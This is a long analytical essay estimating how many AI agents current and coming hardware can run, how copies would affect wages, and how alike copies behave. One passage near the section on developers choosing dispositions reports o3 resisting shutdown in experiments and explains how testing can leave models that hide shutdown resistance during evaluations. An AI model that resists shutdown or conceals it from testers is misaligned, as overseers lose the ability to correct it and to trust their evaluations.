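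Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes 6ND operations. If a cluster of machines finishes the job in t seconds, it performs 6ND/t operations a second. Since each new token takes 2N operations, the same cluster can write

(6ND/t) ÷ 2N = 3D/t tokens a second.

If the training text and training time stay the same, the size of the model doesn't affect how many copies the training hardware can run. A model ten times as large needs ten times as much compute per token, but training it also takes ten times as much hardware.

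Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so the same cluster could generate 60 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or about 6.9 million a second. That is enough to run about 690,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that people think at around 380 words a minute, or a little over eight tokens a second, so each copy would run slightly faster than a person thinks.

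The figure of 690,000 copies includes only what the training cluster could run on the day training ends. The developer probably owns other chips, since final training runs use a minority of R&D compute. It could also rent more.

### What the formula leaves out

Besides processing text, training now includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from whatever led to success. This takes a lot of compute that D doesn't measure. If 50 of the 100 days in the example went to reinforcement learning, the cluster processed its 20 trillion tokens in the other 50. The correct t is then 50 days, and the cluster could run twice as many copies.

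A bigger problem is that the formula counts only arithmetic. To write a token, a chip also has to fetch the weights from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. At four bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds.

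One reading of the weights can serve every session in a batch, which makes large batches efficient. But each session also stores its own results for the tokens it has already processed, and the chips have to read these again for every new token. In a session with about 8,500 tokens of context, these results take up about 265 megabytes. Epoch AI calculates that the memory traffic for 1,000 new tokens takes 868 milliseconds for the weights, plus half a millisecond for each session. Going from one session to 870 therefore adds only about 50% to the time. Beyond that point, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding a session just slows the others down.

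The rack writes far fewer tokens than its arithmetic speed suggests. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its weights for any one token, so a token should take 64 billion operations. At its peak speed of 720 quadrillion operations a second, the rack could process 11 million tokens a second. After fitting its calculation to 111 test runs on real hardware, Epoch AI estimated that the rack writes about 400,000 a second. Much of the difference arises because the model also has to read, in this case 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. The rest comes from inefficiencies such as chips waiting for one another.

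Longer contexts reduce the number further. The table below covers the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last column shows Epoch AI's estimates of total output divided by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch considered acceptable to users.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Sessions at 35 tokens a second |
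|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips could run 40 times as many short chats as sessions with very long contexts. Agents tend to have long contexts, since a coding agent accumulates files, commands and error messages as it works. However, the figure in the bottom row is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treated each request as new. An agent's next request mostly repeats its last one, and a server that has kept the earlier results doesn't have to process the repeated part again.

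Hardware can also serve more agents when they use tools, because an agent writes nothing while it waits for a test or a folder search to finish. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which describes a hardware benchmark, uses waiting times drawn from real tool calls, with a median of about one second and a range of up to five. An agent that writes 300 tokens at 60 a second and then waits for one second is writing for five seconds out of every six. The hardware could serve about a fifth more of these agents if it had enough memory to hold the waiting agents' stored results.

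### Fewer copies with more compute each

An owner with a fixed amount of compute can run many copies with little compute each, or fewer copies with more. This choice matters more for models that reason at length before answering. If a hard problem takes 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer, each of the 690,000 copies in the example will take 100 times as long to finish, so together they will solve only as many problems per day as 6,900 copies that could answer directly.

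The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers improve their models mainly by using more compute for each answer, they will be able to run fewer copies of each new model at first. The first AI that can do a scientist's job might then need so much compute that its developer could run only a few hundred copies.

Such a shortage might not last long. Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year. If that continued, a developer that could afford to run 1,000 copies of a new AI scientist could run 13,000 equally good ones for the same money a year later. Part of the fall in cost comes from better chips, so multiplying this figure by the growth in hardware would count that part twice.

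The owner can also choose between more copies and faster ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for AI development, projects that a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. At human speed, the same compute could run about 50 million copies. It might run even more, because chips usually produce more tokens in total when each copy runs slowly.

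A million fast copies could do as many separate jobs in a year as 50 million slow ones, but they would finish a single long job much sooner if its steps had to be done in order. A forecast of the number of copies is therefore incomplete without their speed.

### Earlier forecasts

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. His estimate relied on a model by Ajeya Cotra, which forecast the compute needed for training partly from the computing power of the human brain. For example, if training took 10^30 operations and each copy needed 10^14 operations per second, a copy would use about 3 × 10^21 operations a year, so the training compute could run about 300 million copies for a year.

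That number is so high because the training run would use 10^30 operations, 10,000 times the 10^26 that Grok-3 was the first to exceed. If human-level AI needs a much smaller training run, and each copy still needs 10^14 operations a second, the developer will start with far fewer copies.

*Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many artificial general intelligences developers could run, quotes two lower figures. One is an estimate of 300,000 copies for GPT-4. The other comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances" of it. The essay also notes that the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so 100 million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would increase that workforce by about three quarters.

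In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could already deploy on the tasks its models could do. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, which implied 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second calculation started from about four billion ChatGPT messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each, and added a quarter for other customers, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two calculations gave a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

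Converting tokens into workers was harder. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens a day would equal about 80 million people. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, a day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have had the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

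Comparing AI with the brain gives a different estimate. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day could have run only about 100,000 brains. The estimates based on thinking speed and on brains differ by a factor of 800, though both start from nearly the same hardware. Most of the difference comes from how much computing each counts as one person's work. The estimate based on software tasks seems the most useful of the three because it measures how much compute a model used to finish a job, but it may not apply to other kinds of work.

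### How many agents one chip can run

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures how many AI agents a system can run at once. The test replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns, some with more than 100,000 tokens of context. The testers keep doubling the number of simulated agents until the system becomes too slow, then narrow down the largest number the system can sustain. The first round used an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and set three minimum speeds for each agent: 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. A system can serve more agents when the required speed is lower.

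Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives NVIDIA's results from that round. A GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once, while an older H200 ran 1.4. Per megawatt, the GB300 ran 61,400 agents and the H200 ran 2,600. At the GB300's rate, chips drawing 100 megawatts could run about six million agents. The whole data centre would need more than 100 megawatts, because Artificial Analysis measured only the power used by the processors and their memory, not by cooling and networking.

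The comparison slightly favors the GB300, because NVIDIA itself tuned the GB300's software, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that a vendor might get better performance from it. But NVIDIA reports a large advantage for the GB300 at both 20 and 60 tokens a second, and tuning alone is unlikely to explain a 41-fold difference per chip. An estimate of the agent population based only on the number of chips, not their type, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

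### An estimate for the end of 2027

The most thorough estimate so far is Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Li and Bye projected how much high-bandwidth memory suppliers would ship from 2025 through 2027. AI chips need this fast memory, and its short supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye then calculated how many GB300s or equivalent chips the projected supply would allow, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code.

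Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips in its analysis could run between 33 and 171 million concurrent agents using the most capable models. Claude Fable 5 is more demanding, so the same chips could run only 30 to 60 million agents on it. They could run about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs much less computing power.

Li and Bye also convert agents into full-time employees. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. An agent that never stops therefore works as many hours as 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 employees:

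| Model | Concurrent agents | Full-time employees with the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models, low estimate | 33 million | 140 million |
| Most capable models, high estimate | 171 million | 700 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so even the low estimate exceeds their total working hours.

As a rough check on the middle step, 1.9 billion agents at 57.5 per chip would need 33 million GB300s. If the most capable models ran on those same chips, each chip would support one to five agents. This fits with the leading models being larger and more expensive to run than DeepSeek's.

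The sizes of closed models are secret, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how many agents can run on each chip. Epoch AI's full report also uses the cost of an hour of agent work, which gives a rough answer because providers have to pay for their chips. As a made-up example, if a chip costs four dollars an hour and an hour of agent work costs the provider two dollars, the chip must be running about two agents. An outsider who sees only the price would also have to guess the provider's profit margin, and any error in that guess would carry over to the estimate.

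Converting agents into an equivalent number of employees only compares hours. Agents often work much faster than people, but the quality of their work varies. An hour of an agent's work could be worth a day of a person's on one task and nothing on another.

The factor of 4.2 also requires a steady supply of work. Some tasks, such as processing a batch of 10,000 documents, can wait until three in the morning, but customers who want help at noon need it then. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak times and given them incentives to use its models at other times, so demand is evidently uneven. If a chip is busy only during office hours, each agent it can run works about as many hours as one employee, rather than as many as 4.2 employees.

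### How fast the limit is rising

As mentioned earlier, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Chips are usually measured in operations per second, but *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Newer chips have improved greatly in both, and both matter more for agents than for most earlier uses.

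If today's hardware can run a million agents, the hardware available in two years could run 21 million at 4.6-fold annual growth, but under seven million at 2.6-fold growth. Small differences in the growth rate therefore matter a lot, and a single year is not much evidence for a trend. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, which would give about 12 million agents after two years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the computing power of newly sold chips at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so faster growth in agents would have to come from better memory, better software or smaller models. Owners who move to bigger models will use some of the growth to make each copy more capable.

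### Capacity and actual use

These figures are upper limits on what the chips could run. Li and Bye count the hardware that memory shipments allow, but building data centres for it may take longer. Some of the chips will also train new models or do other work. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

For instance, if the world's chips could run 100 million agents on the best models, and the companies that own those models had a quarter of the chips, they could run 25 million. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute to run models in 2025. At that share, the companies could run 11 million agents, before allowing for hours when demand is low.

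Token counts give a rough idea of actual use. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process around five billion tokens a second. If one token in nine is output, as in the short requests above, that equals about 16 million sessions writing nonstop at 35 tokens a second. The table above gave a limit of 570 million sessions for requests of that kind, on less than half of the world's AI computing power. Many of the remaining chips train models or run sessions with longer contexts, and some of the models in use are larger than Kimi K2.6, so the gap doesn't mean that those chips are idle.

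Figures for individual companies are smaller still. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimates that, with 25,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written, this comes to about a million written tokens per employee per day. An agent writing nonstop at 35 tokens a second produces three million a day. Meta's staff therefore used the equivalent of fewer than 30,000 agents running nonstop, or about one for every three employees.

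Anthropic reportedly had a similar number of agents, roughly 30,000, working inside the company at any moment in August 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies divide their compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor such figures. Regular publication would help forecasters, who mostly have to use chip sales and token counts to infer how many agents are running.

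However, use is quickly catching up with supply. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in supply. Epoch AI also asked what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. They would need between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second, or roughly 6 to 114 million agents writing 35 tokens a second each. With the longest contexts, the GB200s and GB300s of late 2025 could have run only 14 million agents.

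It is less clear that customers will pay for hundreds of millions of agents by the end of 2027. Li and Bye calculate that using only 20% of the projected compute to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. AI companies' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by then if it kept growing fivefold annually. Prices will probably fall, which would narrow the gap in dollars, but many of the copies that the hardware could run would never start unless customers found enough work for them.

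### Estimates that count only minds

Some forecasts of AI populations count "digital minds", meaning computer systems that can have experiences. These forecasts can't be compared directly with the numbers above, because a billion concurrent agents might include a billion digital minds or none, depending on whether such systems can have experiences.

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median respondent gave digital minds a 20% chance of existing by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. Many expected rapid growth after the first one, and thought that within a decade digital minds could together have as much capacity for wellbeing and suffering as billions of people.

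That last forecast measures capacity for welfare, which can differ from the number of minds. A million digital minds would match a billion people if each could feel as much as a thousand people, but it would take a trillion if each could feel only a thousandth as much as one person. A forecaster can use chip shipments to estimate how many agents could run, but not how much each one feels.

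## What copies would earn and which AIs would be copied most

The chips shipped through 2027 may be able to run more agents than customers want at today's prices. The number of agents that owners run will depend on how much a copy earns per hour, which tends to fall with each added copy.

### Why pay would fall towards the cost of hardware

When pay for contract lawyers rises, more students go to law school, and the extra lawyers arrive years later. If a lawyer is software, the supply can grow as fast as someone can pay for machines to run more copies.

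In his essay on uploads in Extropy (1994), Hanson imagined an upload who practises contract law and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so copying continues until wages approach the lowest wage that any capable upload will accept. There are then more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them copies of this one upload, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

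Hanson thought copying could stop for either of two reasons. Uploads might decide that another copy's life was no longer worth living at the going wage, or the wage might no longer cover a copy's upkeep. Only the second reason matters to the owner of a trained model. The owner collects what customers pay for the model's work, and gains from another copy as long as an hour of its work sells for more than an hour of hardware costs.

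Suppose people earn 20 dollars an hour for a certain job, and an AI can do it equally well on hardware that costs 2 dollars an hour. Suppose pay is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, so four times as many workers means half the pay. With n times the original workforce, pay is 20/√n dollars an hour. Pay falls to the hardware cost of 2 dollars when √n = 10, so copying stops when the workforce is 100 times its original size.

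| Workers, as a multiple of the original workforce | Pay per hour | Left after paying for hardware | Total hourly pay per original worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $18 | $20 |
| 4 | $10 | $8 | $40 |
| 25 | $4 | $2 | $100 |
| 100 | $2 | $0 | $200 |

Total pay rises tenfold while pay per worker falls by 90%, and by the end nearly all of that total goes to whoever supplies the hardware. A person who used to earn $800 a week at this job would now be offered $80. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) notes that, under standard economic models, wages for most jobs could fall below what a human needs to live on.

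Hanson didn't conclude that most people would end up poor, because he expected total wealth to rise. A person who owned shares in many kinds of business, including the firms that lent money to uploads, could get richer even while losing the ability to earn a wage. People who owned nothing but their skills would need help. Hanson thought governments would do better to tax uploads and copies, and compensate the people who lost out, than to forbid copying.

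This assumes that a copy can replace a person at the job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from November 2026 in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models did real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. In jobs like these, copies compete with people for some of the tasks, so pay for the whole job need not yet follow the price of hardware.

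### If chips are scarce

The 2-dollar floor also depends on anyone being able to get more hardware at the same price. Suppose there are only enough chips for 25 times the original workforce. Pay then falls only to 4 dollars an hour, and model owners bid against one another for chips until an hour of hardware costs 4 dollars too. A copy still earns no more than its hardware costs, so the extra 2 dollars an hour goes to the chip owner. Shulman describes the same process, in which people who want more copies bid up the price of computing until it meets the falling wage.

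Much of the evidence from autumn 2026 is consistent with this. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four types of NVIDIA chip by 17% to 21% from October (Scott, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, 2026). NVIDIA announced quarterly data centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% in a year. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so about three quarters of its revenue was left after the direct cost of what it sold (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, 2026).

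Customers were renewing leases on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, by then several years old, at up to twice the original price. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported this from the company's November earnings call in *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), and added that the price of using AI models was still falling. Both can happen at once. If the rent on a chip doubles from 2 to 4 dollars an hour, but better software and more efficient models let it do five times as much work, each piece of work costs 60% less. The falling wages Hanson described were also per product, not per hour.

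Later in November, there were signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported mixed changes in the week to 28 November. The B300 fell to $10.85 an hour, the B200 rose to $9.52, and prices for the older H100 and H200 also rose. Ten days earlier, Epoch AI had written that demand continued to outstrip supply. A few weeks of mixed prices can't show whether the shortage is ending. If it does end, rents should fall towards the cost of supplying chips, and copies' pay should fall with them.

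The speed of hardware growth determines how long that takes. In the invented case, if the number of copies that chips can run grows 4.6-fold a year, as agent capacity recently did, the workforce takes about three years to reach 100 times its original size. If the number grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about five years.

The floor also falls as chips improve. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. In the invented case, if the cost of hardware fell from 2 dollars an hour to 1 dollar, copying would continue until the workforce was 400 times its original size.

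### Growing demand, bottlenecks and monopoly

A common reply to Hanson is that there is always more work to do. More demand means more copies and a slower fall in pay, but it keeps pay above the cost of hardware permanently only if demand always grows faster than the supply of chips. In the invented case, if demand grew until customers would pay twice as much at every size of workforce, copying would stop at 400 times the original number instead of 100, and pay would still end at 2 dollars. If pay were instead less sensitive to numbers, varying with the inverse cube root of the workforce, copying would stop at 1,000 times the original number, again with pay at 2 dollars.

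When a job needs several skills and copies make some of them cheaper, the skills that are still scarce can become more valuable. Suppose a building survey sells for 100 dollars and takes four hours of drafting and one hour on site, all at 20 dollars an hour. Copies then do the drafting for 2 dollars an hour, or 8 dollars in total. If competition between firms lowers the price of a survey to 60 dollars, 52 dollars are left for the person who visits the site, more than double the original pay. This lasts until a robot can visit sites or enough drafters retrain as inspectors. Hanson likewise expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early uploads would lack good bodies.

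If copies can do all the tasks, adding copies of one kind can support the pay of other kinds for a while. For example, more AI programmers write more code that needs testing, which creates work for AI testers. But owners will add both kinds, so this again delays the fall in pay but doesn't make it smaller.

An owner with no competitors would stop copying earlier. In the invented case, if one company owns all the copies and the human workers are too few to matter, its hourly profit per original worker is n(20/√n − 2). This is highest at n = 25, where the company charges 4 dollars and makes a profit of 50 dollars. At 100 times the original workforce, it would make no profit. Hanson expected something like this, because whoever pays to train an upload has to sell its labour well above running cost to recover the investment. He thought families of copies might centralise decisions about copying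 to keep their prices up.

AI developers can do this more easily than uploads could, because each decides how many instances of its closed models to run. Anthropic earns about two dollars for every dollar of compute, as mentioned earlier, which suggests that it charges well above running cost. But rivals limit what it can charge. Suppose an open model costs 2 dollars an hour and finishes eight jobs in that time, while the leading model finishes ten. Customers who care only about finished jobs will pay at most 2.50 dollars an hour for the leading model.

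Competition of this kind seems strong so far. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen 47% a quarter, which by Epoch AI's comparison is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall in the price of lithium batteries. Developers haven't been able to keep the price of last year's abilities from falling, though they may earn good margins on their newest models.

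### How a huge population can have few originals

A firm that needs 1,000 human tax advisers has to hire the thousandth-best applicant along with the best. If the advisers are software, the firm can run 1,000 copies of the best one. Buyers can therefore fill a whole profession with copies of one original, even if each buyer chooses separately.

Strong competition magnifies small differences between models. Suppose every copy costs $2 an hour to run and does one job an hour, and the price has fallen to $2 a job. A new model then appears that does 1.05 jobs an hour for the same running cost. Its owners add copies until the price falls to about $1.90 a job. Every copy of the old model now loses almost 10 cents an hour, so the new model takes all the work.

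Hanson thought the first few uploads might keep a strong lead if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload, or if even the earliest uploads ran very fast. They would have more experience, lower costs and a record that customers could check. "Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might then fill almost every kind of job. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a world of emulated people, Hanson calls the copies of one person a clan and expects a small number of clans to dominate.

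Income from AI is already concentrated in a few companies. In October 2026 Epoch AI put annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese developers had $11 billion between them:

| Company | Annualised AI revenue, billions of dollars | Share of the eight companies' total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 56% |
| OpenAI | 40 | 34% |
| ByteDance | 4.0 | 3% |
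| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2% |
| Z.ai | 1.8 | 2% |
| Moonshot | 1.0 | 1% |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 1% |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 1% |

Two companies thus earned about 90% of the total for these eight, though the list leaves out Google and other large American developers.

Revenue is a poor guide to the number of copies, however. If an hour of work by a Chinese model cost a tenth as much as an hour by an American one, the $11 billion would buy slightly more hours than the $105 billion. Many of these Chinese models also have open weights, so other companies and private users can run them without paying the developer. Running agents might therefore be much less concentrated than revenue. A comparison with Hanson's clans would also depend on how each company's copies are split among the several models it sells.

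Early language models have not kept their lead in the way Hanson expected early uploads to. An upload who has practised law for fifty subjective years has experience that no newcomer can match, but a language model's owner trains a successor with better methods and more data, then moves customers to it. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals in 2023, and hardly anyone would choose it for a difficult job now. The developer has lasted, carrying its data, methods and customers from one model to the next. The nearest thing to a clan today is therefore a company's series of models, in which new members regularly replace old ones.

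Several things keep any one lineage from replacing all the others. Buyers use cheap models for easy jobs and expensive ones for hard jobs, and a model that leads in programming may be worse at something else. A model's success can also create demand for its rivals. If most banks used one model to detect fraud, criminals would study that model, and a bank with a different one would be safer. Hanson thought that large families of copies would do worst in trades that reward originality and best in trades like contract law, where a standard worker with a known record is an advantage.

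### Willingness to work, to be copied and to be ended

The uploads who multiply would be unusual as well as able. In Hanson's account, falling wages select for those who value life even when it is hard, and investors speed this up by lending to candidates with the most extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would be at a disadvantage, but so would those who made copies just for company, because the extra copies wouldn't earn enough to cover their costs.

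Hanson also expected selection to favour uploads that don't see the end of one copy as death. A copy might take on a venture that would probably fail and leave it unable to pay for its hardware. Some uploads would call that death, but others would compare it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, because only the experience since the last copy was made would be lost.

Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An emulated person still gets tired, bored and distracted. Suppose an emulated programmer does ten units of work in her best hour but averages four over the day. Her owner could save her state at the start of the best hour, run a copy for that hour, delete it and start a fresh copy from the same state. This would raise output from the same hardware by a factor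 of 2.5, but it would mean deleting a copy every hour. For longer jobs, the owner would need to save new states after a copy had learned what the job required.

The owner could also test teaching methods on many copies and use the copy that learned best as the template for the next round. Because copies' values can change as their experiences differ, each copy could agree to be deleted before it had changed much. The group could then trust copies whose loyalties it had tested thoroughly.

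A group of emulations that objected to deletion could do none of this. Shulman argued that once wages had fallen to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity would let emulations that accepted deletion outbid all others for machines. He thought people suited to being copied and deleted in this way already existed. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

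Temporary copies could provide these gains without being ended. Karnofsky suggests in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* that a copy could finish its task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly so that it cost little. This would weaken the pressure to accept deletion, though retired copies would still use some hardware.

Hanson accepted much of the economics but not the conclusion. In his Overcoming Bias reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he pointed out that the copy with the best average performance across all tasks may be worse at each one than a copy that has adapted to it. Copies that adapt to different jobs are hard to merge again, so a group that keeps returning to one saved state loses much of what its members learn. Values may also be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, which would make it difficult to keep them the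 same across a large group.

Hanson also thought that ordinary contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wanted from shared values. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer cover its costs. This would select for people who accept such terms peacefully, but not for devotion to a group. Hanson expected all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of one intensively trained original, and to cooperate a little better for that reason, but he saw no reason to expect this across a whole economy. He seems right on this point, since Shulman shows why willing groups would have an advantage but not how large they would become.

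### When developers choose the dispositions

Shulman made a similar argument about intelligent programs in general, not just emulated people, in the abstract of his January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Today's AI already works somewhat as he described. Each new session starts from the same saved weights, does a task and ends. The gain from restoring a rested state is probably smaller for AI because, as Sotala points out, an AI might never need boredom built into it.

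The larger difference is that developers train dispositions deliberately. Evolution among uploads would change the population only by copying some volunteers and not others. A developer can change how a model responds to the end of a session in one training run, and every copy of the new weights will have the change, so the market selects among developers' decisions.

This gives developers some freedom, but how much depends on their profits. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse 5% of profitable jobs on ethical grounds. If an hour of work sells for 4 dollars and the hardware costs 2, the model still earns 1.80 dollars an hour on average after costs. If the price has fallen to 2 dollars, the model loses 10 cents an hour, and a rival that accepts those jobs replaces it. A shortage of chips can keep the price of work high, but a developer that rents its chips doesn't benefit, because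 the rent rises too. To keep running such a model, the developer needs an advantage over its rivals, cheap hardware of its own, or a law that makes every developer refuse the same jobs.

Training also doesn't always produce the disposition a developer wants, as the shutdown experiments with o3 showed. Customers would do little to correct this fault, because a model that resists shutdown only in rare situations is just as useful on an ordinary day. Testing can also make concealed resistance more common among the models that remain. If six of ten candidate models accept being shut down, three openly resist, and one would resist but hides it during tests, a developer that discards the three open resisters raises the share of concealed resistance from one in ten to one in seven.

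Customers also select for qualities that Hanson and Shulman discussed less, such as being pleasant to talk to. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users who were attached to GPT-4o complained, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI ran the model for longer than it had planned because people liked it.

### Old models and fixed values

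OpenAI could restore GPT-4o because it still had the weights, unchanged. Hanson worried that an upload might go mad or stop learning after several hundred or several thousand subjective years, and suggested that its family would keep backups from when it was younger. A model with fixed weights doesn't age in this way, because running it doesn't change the weights.

Storing an old model is cheap, but running it uses chips that could run a better one. If the price of the same work falls 13-fold in a year, a job that cost 2 dollars with last year's model costs about 15 cents with a new one. Few customers will pay for the old model unless they want that model in particular. The number of running copies can therefore fall to zero even if the model's file is kept indefinitely.

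In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, but it didn't promise to keep those models available to customers. If Anthropic closed, whoever acquired the weights would decide what happened to them.

Saving an AI's weights could also preserve its values. Shulman's 2010 paper describes a government that staffs its army, police and civil service with copies of one tested saved state and replaces each copy after a short period of work, before its loyalties can drift. Shulman saw that this could protect a democratic constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Two countries that distrust each other could staff a joint inspection team with copies from each side and regularly reset the copies to their saved states, so that neither side carried away secrets.

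*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make it possible to store a wide range of complex values digitally, that error correction could preserve the record for a very long time, and that storing it at many sites would protect it against larger accidents. An institution built this way could become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt it. Suppose ten sites hold the same weights, each has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the surviving sites replace lost copies every January. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 10^20. The real risk would be much higher, because a war, a court order or a faulty update could affect all ten sites at once.

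Perfect storage also doesn't guarantee constant behaviour. If an AI's values are tied to everything else it has learned, as Hanson suspected, then an AI that keeps learning may change its values along with its beliefs. Its owner could prevent this by restoring the original weights every evening, but the AI would lose whatever it had learned that day. The owner could keep the new knowledge in written notes, but notes can change a model's behaviour too. Even with no new learning, a model might have to apply old values to situations its training never covered. Two officials who promise to follow the same constitution can disagree about a technology its drafters had never heard of.

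Karnofsky also argued that societies of digital people could last a very long time, but he later called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. The exception for intelligent action is also large, since it covers rebels, foreign rivals, and owners who change their minds and retrain the model. A government that wanted fixed values for centuries would have to control all of these people and keep the file intact.

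## How far one copy's behaviour predicts another's

If a government staffed its police with copies of one tested saved state, it would be relying on a single test for every officer, and any fault the test missed would be in all of them. A forecaster therefore can't treat copies as independent individuals, whose different mistakes partly cancel out.

### What correlation does to 100 copies

Suppose an insurer sends each claim to 100 copies of one model, and each copy gets 1% of claims wrong. On average, one copy errs per claim (100 × 0.01). This average is the same whether the copies err together or separately, but the spread around it depends on the correlation between their errors, r, which is 0 if one copy's error gives no information about another's and 1 if they always err together.

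With n copies that each have an error rate of p, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√(n · p(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)r)).

For the insurer, n · p(1 − p) is 0.99. The standard deviation is about 1.0 if r is 0, but rises to 5.5 if r is 0.3, because the last factor is then 30.7.

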